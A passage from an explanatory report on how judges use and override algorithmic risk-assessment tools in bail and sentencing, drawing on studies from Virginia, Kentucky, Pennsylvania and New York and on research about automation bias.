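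The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify most of the better ones, which makes it hard to let those judges override freely while holding the others closer to the recommendations. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree don't help identify them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if all eight were unrelated to a judge's group, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant. A more practical option is to record the facts that the better judges find useful and add them to the tool.

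### Following release recommendations more often

In a RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who usually follow recommendations to release with judges who usually don't. Fifteen per cent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time.

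Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at low rates, but defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the less compliant judges could release more people without affecting public safety if they followed the tool more often.

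Angelova and colleagues measured failures among released defendants, a rate that can fall even while the number of failures rises. Anwar and colleagues measured recidivism among everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained. Their result is more useful because this rate should have risen if additional releases had caused many additional crimes.

However, the comparison is only fair if both groups of judges see similar defendants, and they may not, since the area a judge represents is one of the factors that predict adherence to the tool. Equal recidivism could also have more than one explanation. The additional people released may have been safe, as the tool predicted. Or detention may have prevented some crimes while people were in jail and caused others later, for instance because they lost their jobs. Either explanation would count against the harsher judges' overrides,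 but only the first would show that the tool predicted well.

This study is also less informative about judges' predictive skill than the one by Angelova and colleagues. Judges who follow more recommendations to release are almost by definition more lenient, so the comparison doesn't separate accuracy from leniency. The results mainly suggest that harsh overrides improved safety little, if at all. They don't show whether judges were right to release people whom a tool recommended detaining.

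### The judges' reply

Judges could reply that these studies measure the wrong thing, because the law may direct judges to consider factors besides missed court dates and rearrests.

This reply is only partly convincing in New York. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the risk of missing court was the only legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases, which made up more than 60 per cent of the cases in Rambachan and Ludwig's sample. Their test also allows for judges caring about a defendant's race, age or charge. The test could mislead if an unrecorded fact made someone more likely to miss court and also made jailing them more harmful, as might be true of a single parent without childcare. But such defendants would have to be common in the highest-risk group to account for the results, so the finding that some judges err at the extremes is still fairly well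 supported.

The 24.7 per cent figure is more open to doubt because, as Rambachan points out, the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that judges have the same preferences and private information, and that their preferences don't depend on who the defendant is. If those assumptions fail, some of the simulated gain would come from overruling judges' values instead of correcting their predictions.

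In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so pursuing another aim would have been a legal error but not a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues checked whether other aims could explain the judges' results. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. Concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the weaker judges' results either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who would have behaved alike, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

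The judges could also object that rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime. Police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that criminal justice data reflect existing social and institutional biases. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and an algorithm trained on arrests will give them higher risk scores. A judge who releases them despite those scores may be right about their risk of committing crimes but appear wrong when the decision is checked against rearrests.

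This objection applies less to missed court dates, which courts observe directly. The main New York results used that outcome. In the mid-Atlantic city, most of the failures were rearrests, but Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only missed court dates. Their conclusion that most judges did worse than the algorithm therefore doesn't depend on treating arrests as crimes. The objection applies more to the RAND finding, because its safety measure is recidivism. Some of the harsher judges may also have been trying to ensure that defendants came to court, which that measure doesn't capture.

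Judges have a much stronger defense for overriding a tool at sentencing, where the law lets them pursue aims, such as retribution, that comparing failure rates can't measure.

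## What changed when whole court systems adopted risk scores?

Virginia introduced a risk score in felony sentencing statewide in 2002, and Kentucky made one mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Both states wanted to keep more low-risk people out of jail or prison, but neither achieved a lasting reduction in incarceration. Judges in both states rejected many of the recommendations for leniency, and judges in Virginia also began sentencing people without such a recommendation more harshly.

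### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk score to identify whom to divert. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gains in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. Most of the details below come from the paper's 2019 version and 2023 online appendix.

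The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and chose factors to help predict a new felony conviction within three years: type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier terms of incarceration.

The score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score fell below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or another sentence without custody, though for someone facing more than a year in prison it could also be a shorter stay in jail. A later page showed the judge the score but not the corresponding probability of reoffending.

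Virginia judges could easily ignore the recommendation. They must give written reasons for sentencing outside the guidelines, but the tool only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed. A judge could still send a low-risk offender to prison for the usual term without giving written reasons.

The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with much more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. They think this is mainly because the offenders were so similar. People who have all committed low-level nonviolent crimes are harder to rank than a mixed group.

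### Leniency for some, harshness for others

Judges responded to the recommendation. People who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it. Their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, a difference of nearly two months.

Even so, judges diverted only 44 per cent of the people recommended for diversion. They also diverted 16 per cent of those who were scored but not recommended, so some of the 44 per cent would probably have avoided custody without the tool.

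Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing the change in outcomes for eligible defendants with the change for other felony defendants. They used about 65,000 cases from the two years before and the two years after adoption. The intervals are approximate, calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before adoption | Effect of adoption | 95% confidence interval |
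|---|---|---|---|
| Jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

This null result is much more informative than the one from Dane County because the estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall in incarceration of one percentage point or more. This assumes that sentences for the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

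Judges probably treated an empty box as a warning. The legislature designed the tool only to make sentences more lenient, but sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest. Researchers couldn't have detected this from the gap at the cut-off, which would be the same whether judges had become more lenient below the cut-off or harsher above it.

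Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Ian Ho, a professor of management science, of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. Ho found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. This more favourable result is compatible with no change overall, because it leaves out the people who didn't get a recommendation.

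Ho also concludes, much less convincingly, that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. Recidivism was about 14 per cent among offenders whom judges diverted as recommended, and nearly 26 per cent among those whom judges incarcerated despite a recommendation to divert. But judges may have incarcerated the people who seemed most likely to reoffend, in which case the gap reflects their choice of whom to incarcerate rather than the effect of prison.

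Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite pattern at the cut-off, where people just above and just below should be alike. Those just above it got harsher sentences and were 8 percentage points less likely to be charged with a new felony within three years. This estimate is too imprecise to take literally, and new convictions did not differ significantly, but it does not support the idea that diversion prevented crime.

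After Virginia adopted a separate tool for sex offenders, sentences for rape fell by roughly 24 per cent relative to other offences, even though no score led to a recommendation of leniency. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and people just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. Several judges told them this. The size of the fall is uncertain because the sample was small, with about 250 rape convictions a year.

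### How the effect faded

The gap in sentences at the nonviolent tool's cut-off was largest in the first two years. Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish it from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent later.

They suggest that the training and novelty may have worn off, or that judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. The fall in diversions could also have happened because "low risk" came to include more people. The commission raised the cut-off slightly in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. By 2016, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, 46 per cent of eligible offenders scored as low risk, compared with an original target of 25 per cent. A judge who kept diverting only the safest offenders would then have followed a smaller share of the recommendations.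 This is a less plausible explanation for the shrinking gap at the cut-off, because the gap began to shrink soon after adoption.

### Age and race

Defendants under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to score as low risk than older defendants with the same recommended sentence. After courts adopted the scores, younger defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentence length by about 12 per cent, both relative to older defendants.

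Judges softened this effect. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this was a prediction error, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. But age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so judges who discount it lose much of the tool's power to prevent crime.

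The score didn't include race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the difference in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status. Statewide, adoption had no measurable effect on racial disparities in sentencing, although the data are consistent with a relative increase of up to 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences.

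Results were worse among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cut-off. Their sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to their sentences for white defendants. Part of the increase came from the scores themselves. The rest came from judges making exceptions for high-scoring white defendants more often than for high-scoring Black defendants.

Tulane University reports that Ho found a racial gap in a different group, low-risk offenders, among whom judges more often refused to divert Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate for that group is in the same direction but is small and not statistically significant.

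### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had diverted every low-risk defendant. The simulation makes Virginia an unusually useful case because researchers can compare the results of a rule that applies the tool automatically with the results when judges use the same tool as advice.

The answer depends on what diversion means for people facing prison. The table shows two versions from the appendix, one in which every low-risk defendant avoids custody and one in which those facing prison get 12 months in jail instead. The actual changes by age and race come from the 2019 version.

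| Change after adoption | Judges decide | Automatic, no custody | Automatic, 12 months' jail instead of prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1 point | −19 points | −7 points |
| Sentence length | +4% | −40% | −12% |
| Incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 points | +12 points | +8 points |
| Incarceration of Black defendants relative to white defendants | −1 point | +3 points | 0 points |

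Before adoption, about 790 of every 1,000 eligible defendants went to jail or prison. Automatic diversion would have reduced that to about 600 in the first version or 720 in the second. When judges decided, the number stayed at about 800. Young defendants would have fared much worse relative to older ones under automatic diversion. The racial differences are all small enough to be due to chance.

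In two further versions, Stevenson and Doleac also replaced the sentences of higher-risk defendants with the average for people with the same score and recommended sentence. In one of these, incarceration rose by 5 percentage points, probably as an artefact of the averaging. An average that includes some prison terms is almost never zero, so the simulation counts nearly every higher-risk defendant as incarcerated, including the 16 per cent whom judges diverted.

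The effect on crime is harder to simulate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the published article as predicting "a small increase in recidivism" from strict adherence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this prediction assumes incarcerated people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were incarcerating the more dangerous people at each score, the true increase would be larger.

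The tool's standalone accuracy is identical in every column of the table, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The simulated fall in incarceration doesn't depend much on good prediction either. Diverting the same number of people at random would also have reduced incarceration substantially, though probably with more crime. Judges were mainly declining to adopt the legislature's policy of leniency, which the score was supposed to deliver.

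### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky had used some form of pretrial risk score since the 1970s, but not consistently. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without a financial bond the default for defendants scored as low or moderate risk. Judges could override that default.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years had fallen below its pre-reform level.

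The Intercept (2020) reports a larger increase from Stevenson's research, a 13-point rise in the share of people released without having to post bail in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. A defendant who would once have paid $500 to leave jail, and now leaves without paying, raises this figure but not the earlier one. The reform therefore changed the terms of release more than it changed who got out, though the change in terms still matters to someone who would have struggled to find $500.

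Judges also varied widely around these averages. The median Kentucky judge granted release without monetary bail to only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70 per cent, and others almost never did. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted about 20 per cent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 per cent.

Racial disparities can arise when judges in some regions use risk scores more than judges in others, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that racial disparities in bail grew after a risk score was adopted, largely for this reason. If judges respond to the score mainly in areas where more of the defendants are white, white defendants get most of the benefit.

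Kentucky's law made the scores mandatory and attached recommendations to them at the same time, so the statewide figures can't separate the effects of the two.

### When the tool arrives with other reforms

New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk score as part of a comprehensive bail law. In Lucas County, Ohio, pretrial detention rose after the county adopted a risk score, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Neither change alone is enough to tell what effect the score had.

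Suppose a state introduces a risk score and abolishes cash bail for minor charges on the same day, and the release rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If abolishing cash bail alone would have raised the rate to 72 per cent, the score added only 3 of the 15 points. A researcher who simply compared the rates before and after would attribute all 15 to the score.

A reform can also influence how judges use the score. Stevenson and Doleac note that governors who championed reform appointed New Jersey's judges, while Kentucky's judges had to win elections and Virginia's needed the legislature to reappoint them. New Jersey's score might have had little effect if the state's judges had worried more about looking soft on crime.

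Virginia's results are easier to interpret because its score arrived years after the main sentencing reform and applied to only some felony defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found only one other relevant change at the time, easier access to juvenile records, which applied to everyone. Kentucky's figures are a simple comparison over time, so other changes could more easily have distorted them. But those changes could have hidden a large benefit from the score only if they had sharply reduced release rates.

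Reviews of the wider literature report more favorable results than those from Virginia, but they rest on weaker studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, who combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools. The odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for recidivism, where 1 means no effect.

The first reduction would be large in many courts, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both small. In Virginia, an odds ratio of 0.63 would have lowered the incarceration rate from 79 to 70 per cent, and one of 0.85 would have lowered three-year recidivism from 19 to about 17 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac's estimates rule out both reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of their studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the strength of the overall evidence as low, so it would be unwise to expect reductions of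 that size elsewhere.

Few studies use better designs. Stevenson and Doleac could cite only a few evaluations of real-world effects, including Sloan, Naufal and Caspers's study of a Texas county and Cowgill's study of score cut-offs in Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but also few high-quality studies. This is only modestly reassuring, because in Virginia racial disparities grew among the judges who relied on the tool most, even though the statewide average showed no change.

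## Why do judges follow some recommendations and disregard others?

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia who had the same tool followed it at very different rates, so the tool's accuracy can't fully explain whether they followed it. Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, and disregard one because they distrust the tool or have no use for it. They may also cite the tool only when it supports a decision they have already made. Good evidence shows that recommendations change decisions even when judges already know the score, but there is less agreement about why.

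### Blame

The public can see a bail judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have complied with the conditions of release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If detaining him was a mistake, it never became public.

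In Albright's model, the judge weighs two bad outcomes. A defendant given money bail may stay in jail because they can't pay, and a defendant released without bail may miss court or be rearrested. Albright argues that a recommendation to release makes the second outcome, the visible kind of mistake, less damaging for the judge, because some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the recommendation.

Suppose money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge counts that as a loss of 10. The expected loss from setting bail is 5. The defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge counts such a public mistake as a loss of 40, so the expected loss from release is 8 and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation reduces the loss from a public mistake to 20, the expected loss from release falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant, even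 though the judge still estimates the risk of misconduct at 20 per cent.

If recommendations only gave judges information, they would not change the decisions of a judge who already knew the risk level. Kentucky nearly provided a test of this. From March 2011, pretrial officers there used 12 yes-or-no questions to score defendants from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 called low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. An officer telephoned a judge within a day of booking and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

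The state's bail reform took effect in June 2011. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It did not change how risk was scored. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards the rate rose by about 16 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. But the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had not previously heard it. Albright used the two cut-offs on the scale to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of hearing the risk level.

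| Cut-off | What judges heard differently on each side | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Between 13 and 14 | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the law was about 80 per cent of its later size, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. After allowing for judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above that cut-off got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by roughly 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near it.

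That range is too narrow, both because it leaves out sampling error and because the data from before the law cover less than three months. But a simpler check supports the finding. Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs a score to recognize that these people are low risk, yet their chance of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

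The Kentucky data therefore show fairly convincingly that a recommendation affects judges in ways that a prediction doesn't, but they don't show that avoiding blame is the reason. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to accept a default than to explain rejecting it, and either would produce the same figures. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a reduction in the judge's liability. The Virginia judges who said that a low score gave them political cover support that explanation more directly.

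The recommendations also widened racial gaps. In a March 2024 draft, Albright reports that Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had been about equally likely to get lenient bail before the law. The recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, Black defendants as a whole would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

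Most of the difference arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the law. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response was about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in the Black share of that judge's defendants.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed counties. This is plausible, but the relationship with racial mix is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for whether a county is rural, so some other feature of city courts could be responsible. The April 2025 version of the paper omits the analysis of race.

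### Elections

If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, they should follow them more when voters are paying attention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this with bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

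This timing fits the blame explanation well, because releasing someone against a recommendation to detain is probably the easiest mistake for an opponent to use in a campaign. Trust in the tool is a harder explanation to support, since a judge has no obvious reason to find a score more believable in the weeks before a vote. But judges who became harsher towards everybody before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain, so the increase doesn't show that the recommendations themselves had more influence.

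The additional adherence also seems to have brought little benefit, since pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

### Advice that judges have no use for

In Pennsylvania, judges ignored a sentencing tool almost completely. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached took part, so the sample is small. Those who did were probably more interested in the tool than most judges, so the true rate of use may be even lower. The commission's own analysis also found that the tool had no effect.

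The tool, which courts began using in July 2020, gives a defendant between 0 and 18 points for factors such as age and prior convictions. Judges never see the score or risk level, because the commission had removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias. For defendants at low or high risk, the sentencing form has "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, it has "NA".

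The judges rarely used this advice because they already had settled habits. Some ordered reports after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports weren't helpful, since in many counties a judge can learn the same facts by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail waiting for it. A judge could therefore fully trust the risk score and still have a good reason to disregard the recommendation.

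Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form, and one called a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county used such a tool. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Some judges distrusted the tool. About half worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or thought an experienced judge would do better. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason for disregarding the tool, because judges usually raised it only after further questions and a small majority supported using risk scores at some stage of a case. One judge who was enthusiastic about risk scores preferred a more detailed tool that the county already had.

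Pruss's argument is persuasive for the Pennsylvania tool, although the order in which people give reasons is weak evidence of which matters most. That tool only recommended gathering more information, so the argument may not apply to bail recommendations, which concern the decision the judge is about to make.

Distrust seems to have mattered more in an experiment with public defenders, who represent defendants unable to afford a lawyer. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave them software that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing.

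Some defenders distrusted the software because it lacked information that they had about a case. The software was more accurate even without it, though the worry is reasonable in general. Abrams and colleagues also found that the defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would benefit them. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust.

Public defenders are advocates, so the comparison with judges is limited. A defender wants the best result for a client and may have little use for an accurate forecast of the usual sentence. Defenders could also choose never to open the software, whereas a bail judge often receives the score with the case file. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee use than of how judges respond to advice they have seen.

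### Scores as justification

Judges may also decide first and cite the score afterwards if it supports their decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges cited scores that supported their decisions and dismissed those that didn't as unreliable.

One judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a high-capacity magazine. Another judge advised following the tool when already planning to release someone without conditions. A judge who does this will often match the tool's recommendations without ever changing a decision because of them.

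A score that serves as public justification can still influence a judge who is hesitating. One judge told Esthappan that a score was sometimes "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If the judge would have given in to the victim without the score, the score changed the outcome, even though the judge already believed that release was right. This is how Albright's explanation would work in practice. Interviews alone can't show how often a score changes a decision as well as justifying it.

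Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to legitimize punitive decisions. The interviews support this only partly, because the judge who cited the score to a victim was justifying leniency. Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically measure how this affects who goes to jail.

Time pressure matters too. A judge who had not read the file before a hearing might go straight to the score, but on a quieter day the same judge would look for the reasons behind it. Another judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, because a middling score only confirmed what she would have expected without it.

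Research on child welfare suggests that this preference for extreme scores is common. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions rather than interviews, in which people may misremember or improve their reasons. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones.

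Following only some recommendations may be sensible. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluates a randomized trial covering 4,752 referrals to child protection in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score ordered more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. These supervisors work under different pressures from judges, but the trial shows that people can ignore most of a tool's scores and still benefit from it.

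### Departures in New York City

New York City has the most detailed recent figures on which recommendations judges disregard. In *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) analysed 251,917 first court appearances from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which estimates how likely people are to return to court, recommended release without conditions in 88 per cent of these appearances. According to a recent validation study, 90 per cent of the people judges released after that recommendation attended every court date.

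| Charge | Judge released without conditions when the tool recommended it | Judge imposed conditions or detention when the tool recommended against unconditional release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

A judge who never looked at the tool and decided mainly by the seriousness of the charge could produce much the same table. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the recommendations. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions usually matched recommendations for signature bonds even when staff withheld them, so the 83 per cent for misdemeanours is not evidence that the tool influenced anyone.

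The low figure for violent felonies is more revealing, because research on the tool found that people facing a violent charge are no less likely to return to court. Judges followed recommendations for unconditional release in 48 per cent of assault cases but only 11 per cent of firearm and weapons cases. Fear of blame could explain this, since releasing someone who faces a gun charge can make the news. The law may also explain some of it, because New York's bail statute requires judges to consider any history of using or possessing firearms, even though bail there is meant only to secure a return to court.

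Judges also followed the recommendations at different rates depending on the defendant's race. When unconditional release was recommended for people charged with a violent felony, judges granted it to 43 per cent of white, 32 per cent of Hispanic and 26 per cent of Black defendants. Adjusting for differences in charges, criminal record, housing and other characteristics reduced the gap between white and Black defendants from 17 percentage points to 9.

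Goh and colleagues argue that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool has already counted. This would be the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe. However, the people recommended for unconditional release differ in risk. Their scores range from 19 to 25, and those with lower scores are less likely to attend every court date. A defendant with an old warrant will usually have a lower score, so a judge who treats that person more strictly may be responding to a real difference in risk.

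That can't explain most of the departures, though. Even among people with a violent felony charge and a perfect score of 25, judges granted unconditional release to only 39 per cent. The 9-point racial gap that remains could reflect bias, or facts about the cases missing from the data.

### What could a standalone test reveal?

A standalone test can show whether some kinds of distrust are justified. If judges worry that a tool lacks information they have, researchers can compare its predictions with the judges' own, as Abrams and colleagues did with public defenders. A poor result would show that the judges were right to doubt the tool, though a good result may not persuade anyone to use it.

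Researchers can also estimate how often judges will disagree with a tool by comparing its recommendations with past decisions before a court adopts it. In Kentucky, this would have shown that about 90 per cent of defendants qualified for a recommendation of lenient bail, while judges had been granting it to only about 31 per cent. Following every recommendation would have meant changing roughly six in ten bail decisions. Albright calculates that recommendations would have matched the judges' existing rate of leniency if the legislature had set the threshold at a score of 4 instead of 14. The comparison does not show how often judges will follow recommendations they disagree with.

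Problems in how a court works are harder to find by testing a tool alone. Before Pennsylvania adopted its tool, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University audited its accuracy and fairness. They also projected that counties would order background reports more consistently, assuming that judges would follow the tool. Asking a few judges to find the recommendation on the form might have been more useful.

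Testing a tool alone can't show how blame or elections affect judges' decisions. Kentucky calculated its scores the same way before and after the law, and an election doesn't change how well a tool predicts. Using the same tool, judges in Queens, New York, followed 50 per cent of recommendations for unconditional release in nonviolent felony cases in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2023.

The New York tool also does well on a simple check of racial fairness when tested alone. Among people facing violent felony charges, it recommended unconditional release for 78 per cent of Black defendants and 77 per cent of white defendants. The racial gap appeared only when judges decided which of those recommendations to follow.

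## Do judges defer too much to automated advice?

Judges in New York, Kentucky and Pennsylvania disregarded much of the advice they received, yet people usually worry that judges will follow courtroom algorithms too readily. This worry comes from research on automation bias among pilots and doctors, some of whom followed automated advice even when they had better evidence against it. Few experiments on legal decisions have used judges. Experiments with lay people suggest that the same person can give too little weight to good advice and too much to bad advice, and a court's override rate may not reveal either mistake.

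### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A judge makes an error of commission by setting cash bail because a score wrongly rates the defendant as high risk. Missing a threat described in the police affidavit because the score is low is an error of omission.

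In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were fully reliable and showed that it was wrong.

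Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They linked the bias to attention, since people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This link should concern a court that hears 20 to 40 bail cases in an afternoon.

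The students' error rates are a poor guide to judges' error rates. The students could have avoided every mistake by checking a gauge, but a bail judge has no instrument that shows whether a defendant will return to court. On the other hand, a risk score is wrong far more often than a cockpit aid, so a judge has less reason to trust it.

Medical decisions are a closer comparison, because doctors, like judges, have to weigh uncertain evidence. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. When they pooled the few comparable experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. A clinician who would have made 30 errors in 100 cases without the advice would make about 38 with it.

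The knee-scan and bowel-lesion studies fit this estimate well. On cases the AI got wrong, the radiologists' error rate rose from 27.1 to 33.7 per cent and the endoscopists' from 47.9 to 58.2 per cent, relative increases of about 24 and 22 per cent. Both groups still became more accurate overall, because they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. Automation bias alone is therefore not a reason to reject a tool.

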